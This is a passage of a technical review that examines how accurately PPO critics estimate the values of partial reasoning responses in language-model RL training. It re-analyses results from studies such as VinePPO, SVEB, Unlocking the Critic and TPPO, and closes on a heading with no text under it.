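| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 0.10–0.20 (step 40) | 0.08–0.20 (step 880) | 0–0.04 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 0.20–0.30 (step 40) | 0.15–0.25 (step 480) | 0–0.06 |

Only the 7B critics improved much, so the featured result, DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, is one of the more favourable cases for PPO. On GSM8K, the 1.1B critic's estimates were still off by 0.15 or more at the end of training, even though the problems were easier and the settings were tuned on that model.

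Some of the 7B critics' improvement may also reflect easier prefixes. Estimating a prefix's value from nine continuations involves no learning, so the error of that estimate depends only on how uncertain the outcomes are. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the top of that error's range fell from about 0.08 at step 60 to 0.03 at step 960, so the outcomes of the prefixes in that run had clearly become less uncertain. If the same happened in the PPO run, the critic could have moved toward 65% without getting better at judging uncertain prefixes.

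### Choosing the best of five next steps

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran a top-1 test of whether the critic could identify the best of five possible next steps. Its accuracy was close to the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly. Estimates from nine continuations did well throughout. The plotted results are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and cover roughly steps 300 to 700 of a run of about 1,000, so they leave out the last part of training, when the critic's errors were smallest.

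This test has a problem because so many prefixes already settle the outcome. If the policy cannot recover from a mistake, all five next steps have a value of 0, so none is best. Since most steps barely change the value, ties and near-ties must have been common unless they were removed. The description of the test does not mention ties.

How much ties matter depends on the scoring rule. If every tied step counted as correct, the critic would have been right on every complete tie and scored well above 20% overall. The near-chance result suggests that the test either left ties out or picked one winner arbitrarily, such as the first in the list.

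Picking an arbitrary winner in tied sets would lower the critic's score. Suppose 60% of the sets were complete ties. Any critic would be right on only 20% of those, so one that ranked all the remaining sets perfectly would score 52% overall. A critic that scored 25% overall would be right on about a third of the sets that had a best step.

The same rule could help the nine-continuation estimate. When a prefix is hopeless, that estimate is exactly 0 for all five next steps, and so is the reference. A program that takes the first of the tied steps would pick the same one both times and count a match. A critic's outputs are almost never exactly equal, so it would not gain matches this way.

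The high score for nine continuations is a reason to suspect something like this, because nine samples are too few to separate steps of moderately different quality. If one step has a true value of 0.7 and the other four have 0.5, nine continuations per step identify the best one only about 56% of the time. Consistently high accuracy therefore requires very large differences between the steps, or many ties that count in the method's favour. If the test left ties out and the remaining differences were large, the critic's result is as bad as it looks, because it failed to identify steps that largely determined whether a solution succeeded.

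### A later test with two, four and eight candidates

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ranking test in *Bringing Value Models Back*, with numbers that are easier to interpret. They compared an ordinary critic with a generative critic, which writes out reasoning before scoring. For each of 1,024 problems, they sampled eight candidate segments and estimated the value of each from 32 continuations. Segments were at least 64 tokens long and averaged about 120, which is longer than a typical reasoning step.

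Because chance differs with the number of candidates, it helps to rescale the accuracy $a$ for $n$ candidates so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

$$\frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Rescaled | Generative critic | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.21 | 0.711 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.18 | 0.492 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.09 | 0.332 | 0.24 |

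The ordinary critic was clearly better than guessing. The smallest gap from chance is 0.079, and with 1,024 problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.015 or less. But the critic was still weak, and scored the worse of two continuations higher about 40% of the time.

Shan and colleagues say that the ordinary critic's accuracy falls quickly toward chance as the number of candidates grows. The rescaled scores fit this, but as a multiple of the chance rate, accuracy rises from 1.2 with two candidates to 1.6 with eight. Picking the best of eight is harder than picking the better of two. If the predictions and reference values were jointly normal, an accuracy of 0.604 on pairs would correspond to a correlation of about 0.32. A critic with that correlation would pick the best of four about 38% of the time and the best of eight about 24%. The measured 38.8% for four fits well and the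 measured 20.4% for eight is somewhat low, so only part of the decline needs an explanation beyond the harder task.

The rescaled scores also understate the critic's ability, because even a perfect critic could not reach 1 against such a noisy reference. With 32 continuations, a reference value near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.09. If the true values of alternative segments had a standard deviation of 0.10, a critic that predicted them exactly would match the reference's ranking on 77% of pairs. If the standard deviation were 0.05, it would match on only 66%. Under these assumptions, the ordinary critic's 60.4% is about 39% to 63% of the way from chance to the best achievable score.

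Ties are a problem here as well, and the paper does not describe how they were handled. If a share $s$ of the sets are complete ties with an arbitrary winner, the overall rescaled score is $(1-s)$ times the score on the other sets. The generative critic's own scores can also tie, because they are whole numbers from 0 to 10. With eight candidates, several will often share the highest score, so the critic's measured lead depends partly on how those ties are resolved.

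The scores of Shan and colleagues' ordinary critic with four and eight candidates suggest that it would pick the best of five about a third of the time, compared with close to 20% in the VinePPO test. Ties could account for much of the difference. The longer segments probably helped too, since 120 tokens are more likely to change the outcome than one line of algebra.

The critics may also have been trained under different conditions. In their other accuracy tests, Shan and colleagues trained critics on a frozen policy and tuned the learning rate and amount of training for each model size. If they used the same critics for ranking, those critics were scoring a fixed policy, while the VinePPO critic was scoring one that changed after every batch. "Barely better than chance" therefore describes the raw VinePPO scores for one model on one dataset, and how much ties affected those scores is unknown.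 The phrase is too harsh for the ordinary critic in the later test, at least for pairs, where noise in the reference may account for much of the gap from a perfect score.

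## Comparison with the average reward for the prompt

At the start of a response, a critic can predict success only a little better than the prompt's mean reward does. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique* that the value of the bare prompt equals the expected mean reward of the other responses in a group. At that point, a critic can be more accurate only by being less noisy than an average of a few rewards. Later in the response, it can also improve its prediction by using what the policy has written.

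### The State Value Estimation Benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested this with the State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB), which they published at ICML in 2026. SVEB uses a frozen policy, reference values from 20 continuations, and problems with solve rates between 10% and 80%. Its five domains are Math (general problems), Number (math problems whose solutions introduce more than four new numbers), Science, General (question answering) and Programming (Python tasks).

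The first test used Qwen2.5-1.5B as both policy and critic, with about 1,000 Number problems and 5,000 prefixes. The table gives mean absolute errors, and λ is the setting used for the critic's training targets.

| Predictor | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 responses (no λ) | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| Critic, new data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, data it had trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |

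On new data, the critic and the group average were about equally accurate. On data it had trained on, the critic was slightly better.

At a fixed λ, familiarity reduced the error by about 0.01. Another table in the paper shows a difference of only 0.003, with 0.161 for new data and 0.158 for familiar data, but it apparently takes the first number from the λ = 1 run and the second from the λ = 0.95 run. The same table has the only other result for new data, from Science, where the critic's error was 0.220 and the group average's was 0.215.

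Chen and colleagues then tested all five domains with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy, this time only on data the critic had trained on. They also tested two estimators of their own, Numca and Hista. Numca treats prefixes of responses to the same prompt as equivalent if they contain the same numbers, and averages the final rewards of the responses that contain those numbers. Hista finds the prefixes with the most similar hidden states among the responses to the same prompt and averages their final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. Neither method trains a network, but both need a group of responses to each prompt.

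| Mean absolute error | Number | Math | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 responses | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| Critic, data it had trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca, 40 responses | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista, 40 responses | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| One fresh continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
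| Two fresh continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three fresh continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

The critic's error was 8 to 10% lower than the group average's in every domain. Hista was about as accurate as two fresh continuations, and Numca was more accurate than the critic only in Number. Hista was also more accurate than the group average in all five domains for each of nine other Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues did not report critic results for those models, so SVEB does not show whether larger critics do better.

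Some small differences in these results are probably noise. Averaging two continuations instead of one can at best roughly halve the expected error, and only if nearly every prefix has a value close to 0.5. Yet the error in the General domain fell by slightly more than half, from 0.283 to 0.139. The tables give no confidence intervals, and the critic's lead of 0.003 on new data in the Number domain is too small to show that it is more accurate. Its lead on familiar data is more credible because it appears in all five domains.

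Noise in the reference values does not explain why the critic and the group average have such similar errors. If every prefix had a true value p of 0.5, the noise would give even a perfect predictor an error of about 0.09, but many SVEB prefixes have true values closer to 0 or 1, where the noise is smaller. The errors in the single-continuation row, which estimate the average of $2p(1-p)$, imply that a perfect predictor's error would be at most about 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the domain. Without the noise, the group average's error in the Number domain would fall only from 0.175 to about 0.16.

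### How memory could produce the critic's lead

Memorizing a response's final reward would improve a critic's predictions for its prefixes even if the critic had learned nothing general about reasoning. One can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a predictor mixes the group average $\bar R$ with the response's own final reward $R$:

$$\hat v = (1-w)\,\bar R + w R, \qquad w = \frac{P}{P+N}$$

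Here $P$ is the mean squared error of the group average, and $N$ is the mean of $p(1-p)$ over the prefixes. This choice of $w$ minimizes the squared error. In Number, $N$ is half the single-continuation error, or about 0.11. If the group average's errors are roughly normally distributed, $P$ is about 0.043 after subtracting the reference noise, and the best weight on the response's own reward is about 0.28.

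| Mean absolute error | Number | Math | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, data it had trained on | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Group average mixed with own reward (rough estimate) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The mixture's estimated error is lower than the critic's in every domain, so memorization alone could explain the critic's lead. The calculation does not show that the critic memorized anything, but the critic has no advantage on new data, which fits memorization better than a learned ability to judge partial solutions.

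Hista and Numca may benefit similarly. Chen and colleagues note that when responses to a prompt differ greatly, Hista's estimate for a prefix depends mainly on the responses that pass through it. If the tested prefixes came from the 40 responses in the group, the responses that pass through a prefix include the one it was taken from. Numca has the same problem when only one response contains a particular set of numbers, because its estimate is then that response's reward.

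Copying the response's own reward could also explain why some Numca and Hista estimates differed from the group average by about 0.5 in either direction. It would produce differences of this size on a problem that the policy solves half the time. Chen and colleagues interpret the Numca differences more favourably, suggesting that the prefixes involved made success or failure certain.

However, Hista probably does more than copy. Its errors are below the rough estimates for the mixture in all five domains. Its accuracy also depends heavily on how it compares hidden states, and its error in Number rose to 0.208 and 0.226 with two other distance measures. Hidden states therefore seem to contain information about a prefix's value that the critics in this test did not use.

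### Predictions close to the group average

Chen and colleagues also plotted the difference between the critic's prediction and the group average for each prefix. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and λ = 1, the differences clustered tightly around zero in all five domains. The spread was wider on new data, which they attribute to an undertrained critic. They conclude that PPO's critics collapse to the group average and provide no finer guidance. A critic that had learned only the difficulty of each problem would make similar predictions, even though it does not receive the group average as an input.

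Matching the average of 40 responses may still be useful, depending on whether the unseen test data contained new prompts or only new responses. The description of the test fits either case. If the prompts were new, the critic estimated their difficulty about as accurately as an average over 40 responses, without sampling any. If the critic had already trained on other responses to the same prompts, it could have learned the success rates from their rewards.

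SVEB also gives the group average more responses than it usually has in training. With eight responses instead of 40, the group average's error on the first Number test would rise from 0.164 to roughly 0.18 to 0.21, again assuming normal errors. The critic's error of 0.161 on new data would then be a clear improvement. Venkatraman and colleagues propose combining the two baselines, with a weight fitted to minimize the error in predicting final rewards. A weight of 0 uses only the group average, and a weight of 1 uses only the critic.

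### Estimating difficulty before the response begins

A much larger critic also appears to predict difficulty well. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) froze a 35-billion-parameter policy and critic, then compared the critic's prediction at each prompt with the average reward of independently sampled responses. The predictions tracked the measured averages, but the paper reports this only as a scatter plot, without a correlation or average error. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the critic was more accurate than the average reward of a given number of sampled responses.

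Their training method uses these predictions to choose prompts. Rewards are −1 for failure and +1 for success, so a predicted return $V$ corresponds to a success rate of $p_c = (V+1)/2$. The method combines this with the policy's record of $S$ successes in $N$ attempts at the prompt:

$$\hat p = \frac{S + 3p_c}{N + 3}$$

The critic's prediction therefore counts as much as three attempts. If the critic predicts a 60% success rate and the policy succeeds twice in eight attempts, the estimate is $(2 + 1.8)/11$, or about 35%. For a prompt with no recorded attempts, the estimate is the critic's prediction alone. The method favours prompts with estimates near 50%, and it shifted training toward prompts that a separate run had solved between 20% and 80% of the time. This supports the difficulty estimates, although they also depend on the success records.

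Prompt difficulty still affected this critic's predictions far into long responses. Shen and colleagues found that in failed responses of more than 20,000 tokens, the average advantage on easy prompts stayed below −1 throughout. Since failure has a reward of −1, this implies that the critic was still predicting better than even odds of success. On hard prompts, the average advantage stayed near zero, so the critic was predicting failure. Some failures on easy prompts may have come from late mistakes, in which case the high predictions were reasonable for most of the response.

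The explained variance in two of their 35-billion-parameter runs is also consistent with a large role for prompt difficulty. Near the end of training, it was 0.67 in a run with one response per prompt and 0.37 in a run with eight. The eight-response run discarded prompts whose responses all got the same reward, which removed the clearest differences in difficulty. The two policies also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

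An average over problems can also hide large differences in accuracy between them. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a critic's error separately for each problem. They compare the critic's prediction at a prefix with the average reward of several continuations from that prefix, and rely on the critic for a problem only once its error on that problem is small. Their critic is the policy itself, which writes its prediction as a number in steps of 0.1.

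### Predictions as the response gets longer

*Unlocking the Critic* provides stronger evidence that a critic can learn more than a problem's difficulty. Its critic started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already trained on 45,000 long mathematical solutions. It then trained on 563,200 graded responses to DAPO-Math-17k problems over 800 PPO steps, with γ = λ = 1. Each SVEB critic trained on only about 40,000 responses, if it used 40 for each of about 1,000 problems.

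The researchers froze the critic and gave it prefixes of increasing length from 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 problems. They then tested how well its scores predicted the final outcomes. Only 46 problems had both correct and incorrect responses. Within-problem AUC compares only responses to the same problem, and the group average is the same for all of them, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

| Prefix length (tokens) | AUC, all problems together | Within-problem AUC, all responses | Within-problem AUC, unfinished responses (number of problems) | Share of score variance between problems |
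|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 0.521 (46) | 99.6% |
| 512 | 0.961 | 0.477 | 0.470 (46) | 99.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 0.603 (46) | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 0.645 (46) | 95.5% |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 | 0.700 (41) | 92.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 0.844 (30) | 90.5% |
| 4,864 | 0.979 | 0.846 | 0.921 (14) | 90.4% |
| 5,120 | 0.979 | 0.843 | 0.885 (12) | 90.4% |

After 256 tokens, the critic was very good at separating correct from incorrect responses across problems, but no better than guessing at ranking attempts at the same problem. Nearly all the variation in its scores came from differences between problems until about 2,000 tokens, more than half the length of a typical response in this test.

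*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct. For each of 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the only predictor was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. It had an AUC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had just one other attempt. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917.

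The mathematical critic had probably trained on its test problems, since training visited each problem about four times on average, with eight responses per visit. It may also have trained on the test responses themselves, because they came from the policy at step 700, the frozen critic came from step 800, and the 1,024 responses match the size of one training batch. If so, the near-chance rankings at 256 and 512 tokens suggest that the critic had not memorized which attempts succeeded.

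Even a good critic might score near 0.5 at 256 tokens, because two attempts that have barely begun may have almost the same chance of success. The test used final outcomes but no Monte Carlo values, so it does not show how much better a critic could have done. With 46 problems, the standard error for a critic that guesses is about 0.04, so the scores of 0.60 at 1,024 tokens and 0.65 at 2,048 are probably real but modest improvements on guessing.

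The later scores, from 0.84 to 0.92, are much higher but harder to interpret, because they come from 30 problems at 4,096 tokens and only 12 at 5,120. AUC over all responses to the original 46 problems also rose, from 0.53 to 0.84, so the changing set of problems does not explain the whole rise.

The length limit may have made late prefixes easier to rank. About 62% of the responses still unfinished at 4,096 tokens were cut off at the 5,120-token limit, and in related tests only 8 to 14% of cut-off responses were correct. A critic could therefore rank late prefixes fairly well by recognizing which responses were close to finishing. That is a valid part of predicting success under a length limit, but it does not require judging whether the mathematics is right.

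The researchers argue that the critic does more than detect cut-off responses, because it also ranks well among responses that all reached the limit, with a within-problem AUC of 0.83. However, their grader requires a final boxed answer, so a cut-off response can be correct only if it already contains one. The critic may rank these responses partly by whether they contain an answer.

The unfinished prefixes may also contain answers. The researchers describe them as having produced no answer yet, but the test required only that the response was still being generated. In a sample from the same starting policy, responses contained 1.6 boxed answers on average, so many probably stated an answer before the end. Some of the late improvement may therefore come from judging an answer already stated rather than forecasting one.

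### Progress during training

The same critic learned to distinguish problems before it learned to distinguish attempts at the same problem. *Unlocking the Critic* took checkpoints of the critic from different stages of training and tested them on complete or cut-off responses to 512 problems. Ten versions of the policy each wrote 32 responses per problem, and the table gives averages over those versions.

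| Critic's training step | AUC, all problems together | Within-problem AUC, all responses | Within-problem AUC, finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.608 |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 0.937 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| 800 | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.746 |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.757 |

By step 100, after about 51,000 responses, the critic already had an AUC of 0.913 across problems. Its AUC was only 0.608 among finished attempts at the same problem, where detecting cut-off responses could not raise the score. This within-problem AUC rose steadily with further training.

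Length accounts for some of the critic's rankings. Even among responses to the same problem that had the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower (correlation −0.43). Longer responses were more often wrong, so favoring shorter ones often works. But ranking responses by length alone gave a within-problem AUC of only 0.583, so the critic had also learned something else.

At step 800, the critic still scored the incorrect mathematics solution above the correct one about a quarter of the time, even though both were finished and fully visible.

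## Tracking rises and falls in value within one response

A critic can rank whole attempts at a problem fairly well and still miss the step that decided each one. For credit assignment, its predictions have to rise and fall at the right places within a response. Two studies from autumn 2026, *TPPO* and one by Li and colleagues, compared predicted and Monte Carlo values at many points along the same responses. Both found that ordinary PPO critics missed most of the changes in value.

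### How sharply true values change

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues used 128 continuations per prefix to estimate how the value changed during responses to AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. They looked at six models' correct responses to problems that each model sometimes failed. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these responses contained a sharp rise in value and 5% to 41% contained a sharp fall. Only 15% to 45% had no appreciable fall.

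A single token can cause a sharp fall in value. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 continuations after each token of 1,610 responses to mathematics problems. It defines a cliff as a token that lowers the success rate by more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, and 358 responses contained at least one. In one of them, while factoring 1,092, the policy wrote a 7 where it needed a 3. About a third of the responses with a cliff still ended correctly, because the policy corrected the mistake or reached the answer by another method.

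Some of these cliffs are probably noise, because the test runs at every token. At a steady success rate of 0.5, the test would give a false alarm about once every 360 tokens. But fresh continuations confirmed that the falls were real on average. In Llama-3.1-8B's failed responses to grade-school problems, continuations from just before the first cliff succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it.

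### Flat predictions

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k and tested its critic at 20 points in each of 64 responses. The last point was the completed response, where the reference was the actual reward. For each pair of neighbouring points, they plotted the change in the critic's prediction against the change in the Monte Carlo value. A perfect critic's results would lie close to the diagonal. The predicted changes clustered near zero even where the Monte Carlo value changed sharply, and some went in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening.

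Sampling noise cannot explain the large jumps. With 256 continuations at each point, the difference between two measured values near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.044, so a jump of 0.2 is more than four standard errors. The plot is better evidence than the individual response profiles in the paper, since Li and colleagues chose those responses because they had large jumps.

A critic that cannot assess a step would be expected to make flat predictions. If the step is equally likely to have raised or lowered the value by 0.4, and the critic cannot distinguish the two cases, predicting no change minimizes its expected squared error. Flattening may result from this lack of information as well as from the training loss, which Li and colleagues argue penalizes variation within a response.

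They also followed the critic through training. Its AUC for separating correct from incorrect responses rose, while the share of its prediction variance that lay within responses fell. This share can fall without the predictions becoming flatter within each response, because it also depends on the variance between responses. For example, if the variance is 0.01 within responses and 0.04 between them, the share is 20%. If the critic gets better at separating correct from incorrect responses and the variance between responses rises to 0.09, the share drops to 10%, even though the variance within responses is unchanged.

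The true values may also have varied less within each response, if the improving policy settled more outcomes early. But better separation does not have to reduce the within-response share. When Li and colleagues trained a critic at only a few points per response, both its AUC and this share rose.

### A fall that the critic predicted as a rise

*TPPO* tested whether a critic at least gets the direction of changes in value right. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with PPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems. At each of five training stages, the test covered nine points in each of 512 responses, which gave 4,096 intervals between consecutive points.

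In one response, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ when $a = 0$, then claimed that the only solution was $x = 0$, leaving out the other multiples of π. Across this claim, the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. With 128 continuations at each point, a fall that large would mean that almost every continuation succeeded before the claim and almost none did after it. In a response to a counting problem, the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raised the Monte Carlo value by 0.430, but the critic predicted a fall.

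These are chosen examples, but the critic also did poorly overall. Its sign accuracy was 50.34% at training step 100 and 45.91% at step 500. If the intervals were independent, the standard error for random guessing would be about one percentage point, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the score at step 500.

The critic could score below 50% without having learned the directions backwards. For example, if its predictions rose in 70% of intervals and the measured values rose in 40%, the two would agree 46% of the time by chance. *TPPO* does not report how many of the measured changes were rises.

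The scoring rule also counts a predicted change of exactly zero as wrong. A critic that gave the same prediction at both ends of 8% of intervals, and guessed the direction at random on the rest, would score 46%. Very flat predictions could produce such ties if the software rounded the critic's outputs coarsely.

A similar decline occurs with much simpler critics. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a small network with only four inputs, excluding actions whose true advantage was negligible. As the policy improved, the share of the network's one-step advantage estimates with the correct sign fell from about 68% toward 50%. The decline therefore does not require long, complicated text, although such text may make it worse.

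### Value as accumulated evidence

An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. *TPPO* redesigned the critic around a relation between neighbouring values that follows from Bayes' rule.

Let $V_t$ be the true value of the prefix before token $a_t$, under a fixed policy and right-or-wrong rewards. The value after the token is the probability of success given both the prefix and the token. By Bayes' rule,

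$$V_{t+1} = V_t\,\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)$ is how often the policy writes this token next among the continuations that end correctly. The same rule for failure gives

$$1 - V_{t+1} = (1 - V_t)\,\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the token's overall probability:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \frac{V_t}{1-V_t}\cdot\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

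The fraction $V/(1-V)$ is the odds of success. Its logarithm, the log-odds, is written $\operatorname{logit} V$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\operatorname{logit} V_{t+1} = \operatorname{logit} V_t + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

Each token therefore adds a fixed amount of evidence for or against success. Suppose the value is 0.5, and the next token appears in 30% of the continuations that succeed and 10% of those that fail. The ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75. If the value starts at 0.95, the same ratio takes the odds from 19 to 57, but the value rises only to about 0.98. If the value is 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite and no token that the policy can write will change the outcome.

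*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had used the same identity five months earlier to estimate values without training a critic. Li, Miao and colleagues calculate each token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt. They use the first probability in place of the token's frequency among successful continuations, and the second, which is its overall probability, in place of its frequency among failures.

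In the example above, this substitution would give a ratio of 0.3 to 0.2, or 1.5, and the estimated value would rise to 0.6 instead of 0.75. The error is small when success is unlikely, because nearly all continuations then fail.

### A critic that adds up increments

*TPPO* keeps a learned critic but changes what its output means. At each position $i$, the network produces a number $f_\phi(s_i)$. The first number is the log-odds of success at the prompt, and each later one is a change in the log-odds. The predicted value is the running total, converted back to a probability by the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

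$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

The critic still trains only on the final reward, with no labels for individual steps. It uses cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting probabilities, instead of squared error.

The identity does not guarantee that the learned increments match the true evidence, as *TPPO* acknowledges. Any sequence of values between 0 and 1 can be written as a running total of changes in log-odds, so the redesign does not restrict what the critic can predict. It changes how training adjusts the predictions. Raising one increment raises every later prediction, so the gradient for increment $i$ is a sum of later errors:

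$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}(\hat V_t - R)$$

The gradients for neighbouring increments differ by at most $1/T$. In a response of 4,000 tokens, two adjacent tokens therefore get almost the same training signal, even if one of them ruined the solution.

*TPPO* compared the designs by training three critics for the same frozen policy. The table gives their sign accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column includes only changes larger than one standard error.

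| Critic | All measured changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5% [49.2, 51.8] | 51.2% [49.6, 52.7] |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7% [49.3, 52.1] | 51.1% [49.5, 52.7] |
| Running total, cross-entropy | 52.7% [51.7, 53.8] | 53.9% [52.6, 55.3] |

Changing the loss made almost no difference. Only the running-total critic was clearly better than guessing, and it beat the ordinary critic with the same loss by 2.0 points on all changes and 2.8 points on the larger ones. The ordinary critic did not fall below 50% here, so the 45.91% in the full PPO run may depend partly on the policy changing during training.

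The redesigned critic also did better when it trained alongside a changing policy. It led the PPO critic by 3.9 to 6.8 points at each of the last four stages. However, each critic scored responses from its own policy in this comparison, and the PPO run had far more intervals with no measured change. On responses to AIME problems, which were not in the training data, the redesigned critic had a lower average error than the PPO critic at every position tested.

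The sizes of the critic's outputs suggest why it was still weak. Its first output averaged −0.027 (standard deviation 0.005), and its later increments averaged −0.0005 (standard deviation 0.002). If these standard deviations describe individual responses and tokens, the critic started almost every response at a prediction of 0.49, whether the problem was easy or hard. Its early rises and falls would then partly reflect the problem's difficulty, not just the quality of the steps. The sign-accuracy test began 10% into each response, so it left out the start, where this effect matters most.

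Increments this small also cannot represent the single-token falls that Ko and colleagues measured. Going from 0.996 to 0.004 changes the log-odds by −11, which would take more than 5,000 increments of −0.002, so the critic could predict only a gradual decline over a long stretch of text.

*TPPO* also tried a separate output layer for the starting value. The first output then averaged −0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which corresponds to predictions of roughly 0.24 to 0.36 for most prompts. This version could distinguish more between prompts at the start, but it trained less stably, so the main experiments used one shared layer.

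### How much sampling noise can explain

Sampling noise makes some of the measured directions wrong, so even a perfect critic would not match all of them. The table shows a perfect critic's sign accuracy when each point has 128 continuations and a value near 0.5.

| True change in value | All measured changes | Above one standard error | Above two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
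| 0.01 | 56% | 62% | 68% |
| 0.02 | 63% | 73% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

A good critic could therefore score near 50% if nearly all the true changes were below 0.01. The interval counts in *TPPO* make this unlikely. At step 100 of the PPO run, 2,765 intervals had a measured change, and 1,655 of these (60%) changed by more than one standard error. If no true value had changed, only about 32% would have changed by that much.

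For 60% of the measured changes to exceed one standard error, at least about 41% of all measured changes must have been real. Even if the rest were pure noise, a perfect critic would have scored about 70% on all measured changes and 84% on those above one standard error. These figures are rough because the normal approximation breaks down for values near 0 and 1, where a difference of one or two continuations can exceed one standard error. Still, noise alone probably does not explain why the ordinary critic scored about 50%.

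The filter also raised the ordinary squared-error critic's score in the fixed-policy test only from 50.5% to 51.2%. If the critic were good and its score were low only because of noise, removing the noisiest intervals should have raised the score much more.

The redesigned critic scored 53.9%, the same as a critic that gets the direction right in 8% of intervals and guesses in the rest. If the fixed-policy test was about as noisy as the PPO run at step 100, this score is at most 12% of the way from a guessing critic's score to a perfect critic's.

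The critic may still be good at recognising decisive steps. If only about 8% of the intervals contained one, a critic that got all of those right and guessed elsewhere would also score about 54%. *TPPO* cannot rule this out, because it uses no threshold above one standard error and does not report accuracy by the size of the change. The small increments make this interpretation less likely. For ordinary critics, so does the plot by Li and colleagues, in which predictions hardly moved even when the value jumped.

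A more informative test would keep only intervals with a large measured change, such as 0.2 or more, and sample new continuations from both ends of each. Some of these changes will look large partly because of noise, and the new continuations would show how much of each change was real.

### Differences between individual tokens

Each interval in these tests covers a tenth or a twentieth of a response, often hundreds of tokens. Judging a single token is usually harder because most tokens change the value very little. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared plausible next tokens at points where Qwen3-1.7B was uncertain what to write, using 128 continuations after each candidate. The measured values of the best and worst candidates at a prefix differed by 7.3 percentage points on average. A typical prefix had five or six candidates. If all of them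 had a true value of 0.5, noise alone could produce a gap of about 10 points, so many of the measured differences may not be real.

They then trained simple linear predictors on the model's internal activations to rank the candidates. Even after they excluded pairs that differed by less than 0.08, the best predictor from many layers and settings had an AUC of only 58.7%. Using it to choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain points still raised accuracy from 50.2% to 54.5% on 100 problems left out of its training, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points.

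Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, found that with only eight continuations per prefix, the estimated advantages of early tokens often had the wrong sign. Early prefixes have values close to the prompt's average, so the differences between them are small compared with the noise in the estimates. Training on these estimates worked worse than giving every token in a response the same credit, as GRPO does.

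Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that a prefix alone gives the critic too little information, because the critic has to infer both the correct answer and what the policy is likely to write next. Their critic also receives other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards, and becomes more accurate as the number of these responses increases.

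The extra material must not include the response that the critic is scoring. When Manvi and colleagues included that response and its reward, the critic's training loss fell to zero because the critic could copy the answer. On new data, its token-by-token predictions did not correlate with those of the critic trained without the leak.

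## Why one final reward teaches little about intermediate steps

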